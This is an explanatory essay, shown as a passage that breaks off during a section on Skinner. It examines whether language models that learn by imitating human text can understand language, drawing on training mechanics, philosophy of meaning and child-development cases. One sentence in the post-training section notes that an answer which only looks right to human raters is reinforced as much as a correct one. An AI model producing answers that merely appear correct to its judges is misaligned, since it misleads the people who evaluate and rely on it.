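# Does learning by imitation rule out understanding in language models?

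## How language models learn, and what "imitation" and "understanding" can mean

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text and can then write it. A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train it by changing the weights a little at a time until its output is right more often, rather than by programming its behaviour rule by rule. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on language models.

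Language models learn mostly from text written by people, and a common argument holds that they can therefore only imitate human language, not understand it. Children also learn to speak partly by copying others and noticing which sounds and words go together, and they come to understand. Judging the argument requires some knowledge of what the training consists of and some care with the word "understand", which people on both sides use in different senses.

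### Predicting the next token

Before training starts, a program cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. "Tea" might stay whole while "unhappiness" becomes "un", "happi" and "ness". The developers choose the list of possible tokens in advance, and for a large model the list has 100,000 entries or more.

The network receives a stretch of text and gives every token on that list a probability of coming next. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) uses the example "To be or not to", after which the model might give the highest probability to "be". To compute these probabilities, the network turns each token in the text into a long row of numbers and passes the rows through many layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from other tokens to each token's row, weighted by relevance. In "The student chose the class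 because it was easy", attention adds information about "class" to the row for "it". The last layer converts the result into probabilities.

Suppose the text so far runs "She put the kettle on and made a cup of", and the model gives these probabilities, with the remaining 0.124 spread thinly over everything else on the list:

| Possible next token | Probability p | Cost if it is the one that came next (−log₂ p) |
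|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| coffee | 0.25 | 2 bits |
| cocoa | 0.125 | 3 bits |
| gravel | 0.001 | about 10 bits |

At each point, the training text has only one continuation, the one its writer chose. The model's error there, called the loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to that token. If the writer wrote "coffee" and the model gave it a probability of 0.25, the loss is 2 bits. The training algorithm then calculates which way to change each weight in the network to reduce the loss, and moves the weight slightly that way. If the model later gives "coffee" a probability of 0.5 in the same place, the loss falls to 1 bit. Pretraining, the first and longest stage, repeats this over trillions of tokens of human text.

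*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) does the same calculation for "I really like chocolate", but with the natural logarithm, as most engineers do. This changes only the unit, so a probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39 nats instead of 2 bits. The average loss over all the tokens in a text is called cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity. Perplexity undoes the logarithm, so a model with an average loss of 2 bits per token has a perplexity of 4, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

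Such a loss is lowest on average when the model's probabilities match what people would write in exactly that context, whether it is a nursery rhyme or the middle of a proof. Suppose three in four writers continue a sentence with "tea" and the fourth with "coffee". A model that gives each word a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 1 bit. A model that gives "tea" 0.99 and "coffee" 0.01 averages about 1.67 bits, because its loss is so high when the writer chooses "coffee". The average loss is lowest, at about 0.81 bits, when the model gives "tea" 0.75 and "coffee" 0.25. In this sense pretraining is imitation, and imitation of an exacting kind. The loss measures how well the model predicts the text, not whether the text is true, so where most writers repeat a mistake, the model does best by giving the mistake the highest probability.

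A good predictor is also a good compressor, because the higher the probability it gives a token, the fewer bits the token takes to store. A token given a probability of one quarter, for example, takes 2 bits. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) treats prediction and compression as equivalent. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes current AI techniques as mostly ways of using the intelligence that comes from training one such compressor on a very large amount of data.

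Two features of pretraining matter for any comparison with people. First, the model always predicts somebody else's text, as Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025) stress in *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*. At this stage it isn't rewarded for getting a message across. Second, it predicts one token at a time from what the writer actually wrote, even if its earlier guesses were wrong. Engineers call this teacher forcing. The model's own guesses become part of the text it predicts from only when it generates text. It then picks a token from its own probabilities, adds it to the sequence, and predicts again from the longer sequence.

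According to the theory of predictive coding, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input. Stöpler and colleagues cite this theory and accept next-token prediction as a plausible part of human learning, but they object that language models get so little else.

### Post-training: chosen answers, preferences and checkable results

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but is a poor assistant. Given a question, it may well continue with five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Developers turn it into a usable assistant through post-training, which currently combines three methods.

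In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example requests paired with good answers. This is also imitation, and it uses the same loss as pretraining. *LoopVL* (2026), a report on a model that takes in images as well as text, describes the usual setup, in which the model receives an image and an instruction, and the training algorithm minimises the average cross-entropy over the tokens of the answer. Fine-tuning differs from pretraining in who picked the text. The example answers now often come from another language model, which itself learned by imitating people.

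In training on human preferences, the model has no text to copy. It writes several answers, people rank them, and training makes the kinds of answers they prefer more likely. Usually a second network learns to predict the rankings and does most of the scoring. Human preferences still determine which answers are reinforced, so an answer that only looks right to the people ranking it is reinforced as much as one that is right.

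The third method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, also removes the human judge. The model makes many attempts at a mathematics problem or a programming task, a program checks the results, and the algorithm raises the probability of the steps that led to success. This is not imitation, because the procedure does not measure resemblance to a human solution. However, it starts from a model trained by imitation, and the algorithm can only reinforce attempts that the model already makes occasionally. Developers use this method to build reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer.

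Imitation accounts for far more of a current model's training data than reinforcement learning does. In the research model LoopVL, fine-tuning on chosen answers used 16.81 billion tokens and reinforcement learning used 0.006 billion, a ratio of about 2,800 to one before counting any pretraining. The ratio may be different for large commercial systems, and the amount of data used in a stage is a poor guide to how much that stage affects the model.

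Better evidence comes from figures that OpenAI released in November 2026, giving the loss of 13 of its base models on a fixed set of the company's own code that it had kept out of training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a commentary on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the loss differs little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, models almost three years apart. GPT-5.2 was nevertheless clearly much better to use. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a piece for the evaluation group METR, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast, which suggests that the imitation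 stage is improving quickly again.

Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared reasoning models with public weights and equally good base models. Their scores on a broad index of capabilities still rose over time, at 52% of the speed of the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Roughly half of the progress, then, did not depend on better prediction of human text. Ivanov doubts whether the figure applies to the closed models of the leading laboratories. Some of the progress made outside pretraining may also still come from imitation, because post-training includes fine-tuning on chosen answers, and nobody has published a clean separation of the gains due to imitation from the rest.

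The sentence "language models only learn to predict human text" is out of date as a description of the systems people use. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the step from "pretraining minimises prediction error" to "all the model does is predict tokens, so it cannot reason". They find two mistakes in it. It ignores post-training, and it confuses the task that shaped a system with a full account of what the system does. The second would be a mistake even for a pure base model. But recognising it gives no positive reason to think that a predictor does reason, so that question still has to be investigated.

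### Images, sound and tools

Many current models learn from more than text. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a common way to train them. The developers first train the core network on web pages, books, academic papers and code. They then attach two networks that convert images and audio into rows of numbers the core can process, and train the whole on text, pictures, video and sound together. The smaller model, Flash, went through 26 trillion tokens in the text stage and 22 trillion in the mixed stage. The larger one, Pro, went through 27 trillion and 3 trillion, so nine tenths of its pretraining was still text. Much of the added material pairs a picture or a recording with words, as captions and transcripts do, so the model learns what people say about a scene along with what the scene looks like.

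Developers also give models tools, such as a search engine, a program that runs code, or a set of files. The software around the model, often called a harness, passes each result back as new text for the model to continue from. According to Raschka, pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness lets it apply it. A model that runs a program and reads the error message receives text that no author wrote for it to imitate. Whether such feedback makes any difference to understanding depends on what "understanding" means.

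### Four senses of "understanding"

Millière and Buckner observe that researchers in different disciplines use words such as "reasoning" and "understanding" differently, and that their unstated assumptions about meaning determine which evidence they count as relevant. Two experts can therefore agree on everything a system does and still disagree on whether it understands.

*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists, shows how this happens with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of past measurements. EQUATION computes the distance from Newton's formula, d = ½gt². On one test LOOK-UP gets 83% right and EQUATION only 76%, because the measurements include the effect of air resistance, which the formula leaves out. Someone who equates understanding with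 test performance must prefer LOOK-UP. Someone who looks at what goes on inside the programs will prefer EQUATION, because it contains the relation between time and distance. Someone who cares about performance in new cases will also prefer EQUATION, because LOOK-UP has no answer for a time missing from its table.

Chen and colleagues sort existing views of understanding by where they locate it. Some accounts locate it in a system's internal model of the subject, others in its abilities. A theorist can add to either kind a requirement about history (the system must have got its model or ability through the right connection to the thing understood) or about experience (there must be something it feels like). Chen and colleagues endorse none of these views, and advise asking each time which system is meant and what it is supposed to understand. This is good advice for the argument from imitation,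 because a base model, a post-trained chatbot and a chatbot with a search engine are different systems, and English grammar, strawberries and a grieving friend are very different things to understand.

For language, four senses cover most of the dispute.

Understanding as competence is the ability to draw the right inferences from language and use it correctly in new cases. For example, a competent listener who hears that all the guests but one have left knows that somebody is still there. This sense is close to the ability-based accounts and emphasizes new cases, where LOOK-UP fails.

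In the sense of reference, a system understands when its words or internal states are about particular things in the world. Chen and colleagues imagine an image classifier that labels a picture "class 949". The label is about strawberries because the training pictures showed strawberries and the people who labelled them had strawberries in mind, which can't be learned from the number alone. The requirement about history applies to this sense of understanding.

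Understanding as recovery of intent means working out what a speaker is trying to communicate. A guest who says "It's cold in here" may want the window shut, and a host who replies with the temperature has understood the sentence but not what the guest meant by it. In Chen and colleagues' terms, this kind of understanding is of the speaker rather than the language.

Felt understanding is the conscious experience of grasping something, the click when a proof or a joke falls into place.

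A person blind from birth can use the word "red" correctly. She knows that red is closer to orange than to blue and that nothing is red and green all over, and she can apply this knowledge to objects nobody has described to her before. When she says that her front door is red, she means the colour her neighbours see, and her statement is true or false depending on the paint. If a friend at the kerb says "It's red", she takes it as advice to wait. She has competence, reference and recovery of intent, and she may have the click of comprehension too, but she lacks the experience of seeing red. Anyone who thinks understanding the word requires that experience will say that she understands it incompletely, but that standard is stricter than the one people ordinarily use to judge conversation.

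The other senses of "understanding" can also apply separately. Someone who has picked up the name "Napoleon" and believes he was a pastry cook still refers to Napoleon but gets nearly every inference about him wrong. Conversely, Millière and Buckner mention "perpetual motion machine", a phrase that people reason with competently although no such machine exists for it to refer to. A tourist at the door of a mosque can see from the attendant's pointing that he wants her to take off her shoes, without knowing a word of what he said. So a test result that is evidence about one sense may not be evidence about the others.

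Felt understanding can be set aside from here on. Philosophers disagree on whether understanding requires consciousness, as Chen and colleagues report, and there is no accepted way to measure experience in a machine. The feeling is an unreliable sign even in people, who often feel that they understand something when they don't. The argument from imitation concerns what a system can gain from predicting text, so it must be judged on competence, reference and intent.

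### Where "stochastic parrot" comes from

The best-known slogan for the argument, "stochastic parrots", comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). "Stochastic" means governed by chance. The paper is mainly about the drawbacks of ever larger language models, including their energy use, their expense and the prejudices they absorb from the web. The phrase appears in a passage on why machine text seems coherent, where the example is a set of fluent answers by OpenAI's GPT-3 about a Russian mercenary company. Bender and colleagues argue that the reader supplies the coherence, because people interpret words by building a picture of whoever produced them, even when there is nobody there. The model itself, they write, is "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how those forms combine in its training data, "without any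 reference to meaning".

They argue against understanding in all three of the remaining senses. Their evidence against competence is experiments in which language models did well on comprehension tests by exploiting accidental cues, and did badly once researchers removed the cues. Their argument against reference, which Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller had made a year earlier with a story about an octopus, is that language pairs form with meaning and the training data contain only the form. Their argument against recovery of intent is that training never involved sharing thoughts with a listener, so the output cannot rest on any model of the reader's mind.

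They were writing about systems such as BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3, which learned from text alone, without training on human preferences or checkable results. The experiments on accidental cues are evidence about those models and do not automatically apply to later ones. The other two reasons are meant to apply to any system that learns from form, however well it performs. A model that passed every test of inference would therefore refute the first charge but not the other two.

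## The argument, and three questions for testing it

People give different arguments for the view that language models can only imitate. Some start from how the models learned, others from what text contains or from what children turn out to need. An objection that defeats one argument may not affect the others, so it helps to write each one out with numbered premises.

### Three versions of the argument

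The argument from origin is the simplest:

1. A language model acquires its abilities by imitating human text.
2. Nobody understands what they have learned only by imitation.
3. Therefore a language model does not understand language.

A boy who recites a French poem he learned by ear, without knowing any French, seems to support premise 2. A popular variant of the argument is that language models just predict the next token, so they cannot really reason. Millière and Buckner call this inference the redescription fallacy. In *The Mimicry Trap* (2026), Gilestro answers that brains, described at the same level, just pass on electrical and chemical signals. People can reason even though no single neuron does.

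The argument from form concerns the training data rather than the way of learning:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language.
2. Text gives a learner the expressions but not the things outside language.
3. Nobody can learn a relation from one side of it alone.
4. Therefore a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, and so cannot understand.

The argument doesn't depend on imitation, since it would apply equally to a system that learned from text in a wholly original way. Bender and Koller (2020) give the best-known statement of it in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They conclude that a learner given only form has "a priori no way to learn meaning". The argument is related to two older ideas, John Searle's Chinese Room and Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem.

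The argument from child development appeals to the one kind of learner known to succeed:

1. Children need more than exposure to speech in order to understand language.
2. Language models get nothing but exposure.
3. Whatever children need for this, every learner needs.
4. Therefore language models do not come to understand language.

Bender and Koller also cite research with infants to support their main argument. People who argue this way usually cite evidence for premise 1 and leave premise 3 unstated, although premise 3 is weaker. When a toddler hears "dog" in a busy park, the word could refer to a dozen things, and an adult can rule out most of them by pointing. A child who will hear the word only a few hundred times may need that help. A learner with millions of examples might not, but we can't determine that from studies of toddlers alone.

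### The octopus and the Java programs

Bender and Koller define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), written M ⊆ E × I, where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, something a speaker can use e to get across. Intents are about things outside language, such as a window the speaker wants shut. Understanding e, on their definition, means recovering i from it. They distinguish the intent from the expression's standing meaning, which stays the same across occasions. When a shivering guest says "It's cold in here" in a room with an open window, the host combines the sentence's standing meaning with the situation to work out that the guest wants the window shut.

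They use "understanding" to mean recovering intent, which includes reference because intents are about things in the world. The thought experiment also brings in competence, which is not part of the definition.

Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate desert islands and chat by telegraph over an undersea cable. A hyperintelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O has never seen the islands and begins with no English, but it is superb at spotting statistical patterns. It notices which words turn up in similar places, and in time it can predict very accurately how B will reply to A. It still could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects, because it has only ever encountered the word.

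One day O, feeling lonely, cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. This works as long as A only wants company. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building one, and asks how it went. O doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" stand for, so it can't build anything, but it has seen B respond to similar messages and sends back congratulations. According to Bender and Koller, this satisfies A only because A thinks the message came from B and supplies the meaning. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and urgently asks how to make a weapon from them. O fails because a useful answer requires connecting the words to real sticks and a real bear and then solving a new problem.

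The argument makes a claim about reference, that O does not know what coconuts are, and a testable prediction about competence, that O will be useless against the bear. When Bender and Koller gave A's plea to GPT-2, its continuations were no help. Current chatbots answer it sensibly. This does not refute the argument, because the chatbots have also had post-training, and their training text includes a great deal of advice about bears, which O may never have overheard. But if chatbots lack reference, it no longer shows up as useless answers to practical questions.

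The Java experiment uses an artificial language whose meaning is uncontroversial, since a program's meaning is what it does when a computer runs it. Suppose developers train a language model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. The model gets only the code, without a compiler or any record of what the programs produced, but there is no limit on its size or training time. The developers then give it a program and ask for the output. Bender and Koller think it unreasonable to expect the right answer, because the training included nothing about what running a program is. They add a version for English in which the model also gets a huge collection of photographs, none of them linked to any text. If asked how many dogs in a picture are jumping, the model would have no way to connect the question to the picture.

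In section 9, they consider replies and concede a good deal. If the training data pair text with something beyond text, as captioned pictures do, a system could conceivably learn meaning to the extent that the pairing reflects what speakers intend. They allow that BERT had probably learned something about meaning, in the sense that grammar partly reflects meaning. They also accept that telling a system to treat a marker such as "tl;dr" as a request for a summary may give it a training signal beyond pure form. They do not concede that more text would help, however much is added.

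In their most revealing concession, Bender and Koller grant that a learner could get at the meaning of Java from code that includes unit tests, which are short checks that a program works. A test might state that add(5, 7) should give 12. But they say the learner's developers would have to equip it to recognise and interpret tests, which would amount to partial grounding. The learner may not need that equipment. A model that predicts the "12" in thousands of such tests can lower its loss by learning what "add" does, even if it wasn't built to recognise tests. The tests carry information about the other side of the relation, what the code does when it runs, because programmers wrote them with running programs in mind. Premise 3 of the argument from form is true of a learner whose material carries no information about the missing side. Ordinary text does carry some, because it was written by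 people who could see the dogs they were describing. Experiments are needed to find out how much of it a learner can extract.

### Does an ability's origin settle what it is?

Premise 2 of the argument from origin is that imitation is the wrong way to have learned. The boy with the French poem is a poor example of this, because what shows that he doesn't understand the poem is his inability to answer a question about it or use one of its words in another sentence. A girl learning long division also starts by copying her teacher's steps. If she can later divide numbers the teacher never used, spot a wrong answer and explain what the remainder is for, nobody would deny that she understands division because of how she started. How someone learned is evidence about what they can do, but it becomes weaker evidence once we can test them directly.

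In one sense of "understanding", however, history may matter in itself. The philosopher Donald Davidson gave the standard example in a 1986 address, which Language Log's *Retraction Watch* quotes at length. Davidson is standing near a dead tree in a swamp when lightning strikes the tree. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks home, greets Davidson's friends by name and appears to write philosophy, and nobody notices the difference. Davidson says that Swampman doesn't recognise the friends, because it has never met them, and doesn't mean anything by "house", because it never learned the word in a setting that could give it a meaning. He also doubts that Swampman has any thoughts at all.

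Ruth Millikan had told a similar story, which *On Swampkinds* (Millikan, 2014) sets beside Davidson's. In her story, some molecules in random motion happen to form a person's double. Millikan holds that the double has no beliefs or intentions, because what makes an inner state a belief is the job such states have done in the past. Others find this conclusion absurd and use Swampman as an objection to the theory. They argue, as Richmond reports in *What really lives in the swamp*, that the creature would obviously see, plan and wonder, so representation can't depend on history.

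The Swampman case bears on reference, because Swampman has all of Davidson's competence by stipulation. Anyone who sides with Davidson must therefore say that a being can draw every right inference with the word "house" and still not mean houses by it. Even then, the case doesn't support the argument from origin. On his view, Swampman doesn't mean houses because it has no history, whereas a child who learned "house" by copying its mother has the kind of history Davidson requires. A language model falls between the two, since it has never seen a house but is causally connected to houses through the millions of people who have seen them and written about them. Requiring a history therefore leaves open whether a connection through text is enough.

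Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes the opposite case, a machine that answers faultlessly with very little internal processing. People could type only finitely many different conversations in an hour. A large team of programmers goes through them all and keeps those in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps by imagining how Block's Aunt Bertha would reply. They store these conversations in a machine. When a judge types sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The judge answers with C, and the machine finds a conversation that begins with A, B, C and types its fourth sentence. The machine never gives a silly answer, but Block credits it with only "the intelligence of a toaster", because the wit in its replies is the programmers'.

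Block compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves on to the other. His moves are brilliant, but they aren't evidence that he has any talent for chess.

Nobody could build the machine, because it would have to store far more conversations than there are particles in the universe. There are roughly 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences, so an hour-long conversation of a hundred sentences could go (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 ways. Block replies that the machine only needs to be logically possible, because he is arguing against a definition that equates intelligence with the capacity to reply sensibly to anything said. Ben-Yami disputes Block's diagnosis, arguing in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processing, shows it to be unintelligent.

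Right answers are evidence of competence when they show that a system can handle new cases, but Block's machine has every possible conversation stored, so no case is new to it. A language model can't be a machine of this kind. According to Gilestro, Llama 3.1 70B, a model with public weights, takes up about 140 gigabytes, and its training text takes up at least 30 times as much. The model is too small to have stored all that text, let alone every possible conversation. It can still have memorised particular passages and test questions, so any single right answer might be a stored one. Gilestro also admits that compression alone is little evidence of understanding, because zip programs exploit patterns too and understand nothing.

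In a footnote, Block adds that the machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it and no programmer had ever existed. It would then have no history, just like Swampman, but Block's objection applies only to the machine, because all it does is look things up. If competence is the issue, we should examine how a system produces its answers rather than where it came from.

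Block's other machine is a harder case for anyone who wants to credit language models with understanding. It is a computer that predicts a philosopher's replies by calculating the path of every particle in the philosopher's body. It stores no answers, and its internal processing is complex. Block thinks it would still be calculating trajectories rather than doing philosophy, but admits he has only part of an argument for this. A sceptic could likewise say that a language model predicts what a writer who understands would say, without understanding it itself. But it is hard to say how predicting an inference differs from making one if the predictor has to get from the premises to the conclusion by itself.

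### Do language models learn only by imitation?

Premise 1 of the argument from origin fits a base model trained on text alone, but not most systems in use, which have also had post-training. Gilestro distinguishes five things people call "LLMs": base models, chat-tuned models, agents with tools, systems in which people and models work together, and finished products. He makes strong claims of intelligence for the agents and the larger systems, weaker ones for chat-tuned models, and hardly any for base models.

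The sceptic can reasonably reply that pretraining may supply the abilities and post-training may only draw them out, in which case everything of substance still comes from imitation.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, tested this for training on checkable results. They gave base models and their further-trained versions many attempts at each problem, and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. A model that finds a solution only 1% of the time has about a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 tries (1 − 0.99^256). The further-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with many. The training had apparently made good solutions more frequent without adding new ones. Learning from the written solutions of a stronger model, which is imitation,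 did extend a model's range, and the argument from origin would not lead us to expect that.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) disputed the method because, over hundreds of attempts, a model can reach the right number by luck or bad reasoning. They counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were right, with another language model as the judge, and found that the further-trained models stayed ahead. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, trained a small model for much longer than usual and on more varied tasks. The model solved some kinds of problem that its base model never solved in any number of attempts. The range of problems it could solve grew most where the base model had been weak, and little where it had already been good.

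The evidence from 2026 shows more about how much post-training contributes than about how it does so. In Ivanov's comparison of open models, scores kept rising at about half the usual speed among models that predict text equally well, which suggests that the contribution is large. A sceptic can accept that figure and say that the models only got better at using what they already had. Raschka's distinction between knowledge and access to it is close to this view, and the rapid fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss since early 2026 suggests that the imitation stage is again producing much of the improvement. The most likely reading is that short reinforcement training mainly draws out existing abilities and that long training on unfamiliar tasks can add some new ones.

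But if post-training only draws out the ability to solve unfamiliar mathematical problems, then the model already had that ability from predicting human text, which is evidence against premise 2. The sceptic can save premise 1 by crediting the competence to pretraining, or save premise 2 by crediting it to something else, but cannot do both. The way out is to say that "understanding" never meant solving unfamiliar problems, but then the argument from origin is no longer an argument about competence.

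The dispute matters less for the argument from form, because a ranking of two answers doesn't connect a model to the things words refer to. Java is an exception. A model that writes programs and is rewarded according to what they do when they run has had access to the programs' behavior, which Bender and Koller's imaginary model lacked.

### Three questions

Most of the remaining debate is about particular differences between children and models: children hear far less language, they see and touch things, they have partners who respond to them. Such a difference is a disanalogy when someone offers it as a reason to deny that models understand. Three questions help to show how much any disanalogy is worth:

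1. Do models really lack the feature?
2. Do people who lack it still come to understand?
3. Does adding or removing it change what a model understands?

Question 1 removes differences that are out of date or apply only to base models. Question 2 tests whether the feature is necessary for understanding. One clear case of a person who understands without the feature shows that people don't need it. A person who lacks the feature and doesn't understand is much weaker evidence that they do, because whatever removed the feature may have done other damage. Even a clear case of understanding without the feature may not carry over to models, since a person who lacks one source of information usually has the others, while a model may lack several at once. Question 3 is therefore about models themselves, and can be tested by training two models that differ only in the feature and comparing them.

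Speaking aloud is a simple test case because few people would base their argument against language models on it. Children babble before they talk, and they improve by hearing themselves and getting responses. A text model never speaks aloud. Could that be why it doesn't understand?

Models do lack the feature if "speaking" means controlling a mouth and a larynx. But some current systems produce fluent speech, so a sceptic who meant only making audible words would be wrong.

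The classic case of someone who understood speech without being able to produce it is a boy whom the psychologist Eric Lenneberg described in 1962. *The Relationship between Phoneme Production and Perception in Speech-Impaired and Typically-Developing Children* (Stromswold and Lichtenstein, 2017) reviews the case. The boy had congenital anarthria, an inborn inability to coordinate the muscles of speech. He had never babbled and had no intelligible words, though he grunted as he gestured and made sounds like yodelling when he played. He nevertheless understood what people said to him, both in everyday life and in Lenneberg's tests. He could answer grammatically complicated questions and follow tape-recorded instructions, which gave him no facial expressions or gestures as hints. Many psychologists then believed that children learn to understand speech by producing it, and Lenneberg took the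 boy as evidence against this view.

The boy also had club feet, a cleft lip and an IQ between 70 and 85, which complicates the case. In *Congenital muteness and speech perception skills*, a message to a mailing list of hearing researchers, Stefanatos warns that whatever makes a child mute may also alter the child's brain development or experience. That would be a serious problem if the boy had failed to understand, because it could explain the failure. He did understand, so his other difficulties make the result more impressive, if anything.

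Stromswold and Lichtenstein also studied a second boy, who had severe developmental dyspraxia, a disorder in planning the movements of speech, and no other abnormality. At two years and eight months, he had about three consonant-like sounds and two or three vowel-like ones. When he was three years and five months old, they laid 44 pictures in front of him and read out the words in random order. Many differed by a single sound, such as "wake", "lake" and "rake", or "coat" and "goat". He chose the right picture for 42 of the 44. Even if he had been guessing between just two pictures each time, the odds against such a score would be more than a million to one. His two mistakes, pointing to a half-open door for "hall" and to an eye with a tear in it for "sore", had nothing to do with sound.

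Other children with dyspraxia have done badly on tests of speech perception. In one study, four such children recognised rhymes at or near chance, which the researchers attributed to a deeper problem with speech sounds that affected both speaking and listening. But the boys who succeeded are enough to show that a child can understand speech without producing it. Both boys communicated by gesture, so they could converse without speaking, and their cases don't show whether a child needs other people.

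Adding a speech synthesiser that reads out finished answers can't affect a model's understanding, because the text is complete before the sound begins. Training a single network to produce speech along with text might affect it, but finding out would require comparing matched models. Even if such training helped, Lenneberg's boy understood language without being able to speak, so the benefit would show only that speaking helps understanding, not that it is necessary, which makes the disanalogy real but weak.

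The same cases illustrate how people go wrong with stronger candidates for a necessary condition. Children normally learn to speak as they learn to understand, and speaking may well speed up that learning, since a child who talks gets answers. People who observe only ordinary children might easily conclude that understanding requires speaking. Testing whether speaking is necessary, and not just normally helpful, means studying the unusual children whom ordinary samples leave out.

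People also easily mistake slow learning for a lack of understanding. At two years and eight months, the boy with dyspraxia scored five months below his age in comprehension. Nine months later, he could tell "coat" from "goat" almost without error. A learner that needs more time or examples than a typical child is less efficient, but that doesn't show how much it understands in the end. This also applies to models that read thousands of times more words than any child hears.

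The remaining error is to change the meaning of "understanding" partway through the argument. Someone argues that a text-only model has never encountered a coconut, which is about reference, and concludes that its summary of a contract must be unreliable, which is about competence. The reverse error is to treat a model's high marks in a law exam as proof that its words refer to things in the world. Pointing to the right picture is evidence that the boy connected words with things, but it would take another test to find out whether he could take a hint.

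### Denials that no evidence could change

Some people will not accept any answer to question 3, because they regard whatever a model does as more imitation. Gilestro calls this the mimicry trap. A sceptic starts out convinced that a certain kind of being cannot have a capacity. When the being does something that would count as evidence of the capacity in anyone else, the sceptic redescribes it as copying and so stays convinced.

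Gilestro gives the example of Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston who wrote accomplished classical verse in her teens. In 1772 eighteen prominent citizens examined her to establish whether she could have written it, and confirmed that she had. Even so, Thomas Jefferson wrote that religion had produced a Phillis Wheatley but "could not produce a poet". Her education, which anyone would need to write such verse, became a reason to dismiss the poems as mere absorption. Gilestro stresses that the parallel concerns the form of the mistake and that the wrongs of slavery have no counterpart in a debate about software.

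To avoid making an untestable claim, a sceptic has to say what a system would need to do to count as more than a mimic. The answer must describe a test that someone could run, set a standard that would also count for a human or an animal, and be fixed before the results come in. If every observation, of behaviour or of inner workings, is equally likely whether or not a system has "real" understanding, then no observation can be evidence for or against it, and the word "real" adds nothing.

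This is a fair charge against someone who moves the standard each time a model meets it, but it has less force against Davidson. No test of Swampman's answers would reveal the property it lacks, but that property depends on Swampman's history, which is a public fact that anyone who had watched the lightning would know. In any case, Gilestro defends only a claim about intelligence, meaning the capacity to achieve goals flexibly in many settings, and allows that a system could have this capacity and still lack reference.

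Gilestro also accepts much scepticism as legitimate, including unresolved doubts about grounding, about whether a model can treat a rule as a rule and use it to correct itself, and about whether predicting discourse yields only a simulator of discourse. Gilestro respects the views that meaning requires a body or participation in social life, though these concern meaning more than intelligence. It is also fair to complain that a particular system has no goals of its own, or that a particular test rewards fluency. But Gilestro objects to extending such complaints to every possible system or test.

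Bender and Koller's argument is stronger than the slogan about parrots, which Gilestro thinks was reasonable for BERT and GPT-2 but has outlasted them. In section 9, they name a result that would seem to show that form alone is enough. Some translation systems learn from separate texts in two languages, with no translated sentences to connect them, and these systems might become as accurate as those that learn from translations. But Bender and Koller immediately add that such a success could instead mean that accurate translation does not require understanding. That reading fits their definition of understanding, because a system could match sentences across two languages without knowing what either sentence is about. It is not open to anyone who means competence by "understanding", since translating sentences nobody has translated before is a large part of what a competent speaker of both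 languages can do.

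## Do children learn language by imitation?

According to the argument from origin, nobody understands what they have learned only by imitation. Children are a natural test of this claim because everyone agrees that they come to understand language. Psychologists and linguists were debating how much children copy long before language models existed.

### What Skinner and Chomsky disagreed about

The most famous exchange was between the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who denied that children have any special capacity to imitate, and the linguist Noam Chomsky, who thought they obviously have a strong tendency to do so. People often wrongly retell it as a dispute about imitation, with Skinner for it and Chomsky against.

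Skinner first became known for studying how rats and pigeons learn from consequences. A rat that gets food when it presses a bar will press the bar more often, and Skinner called the food a reinforcer. In *Verbal Behavior*, Skinner (1957) tried to explain speech in the same way, by the circumstances in which people speak and what happens to them when they do. He called a response "echoic" if it sounds like the words the speaker has just heard.

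Echoing matters in this account because it saves time. Parents who want a child to name the alligator at the zoo could wait a long time for the child to say the word by chance. If the child can echo "alligator", the parents can reward the child for saying it in front of the animal, and eventually the sight of an alligator will prompt the word. Skinner thought people learn a large part of their vocabulary this way. But he denied that echoing shows any "instinct or faculty of imitation", because a sound has nothing in common with the muscle movements that reproduce it, and a young child's first attempts are often inaccurate. In his view, they improve because parents reward imperfect matches. He thought even parrots are special only in that they find it rewarding to make sounds like the ones they have heard.

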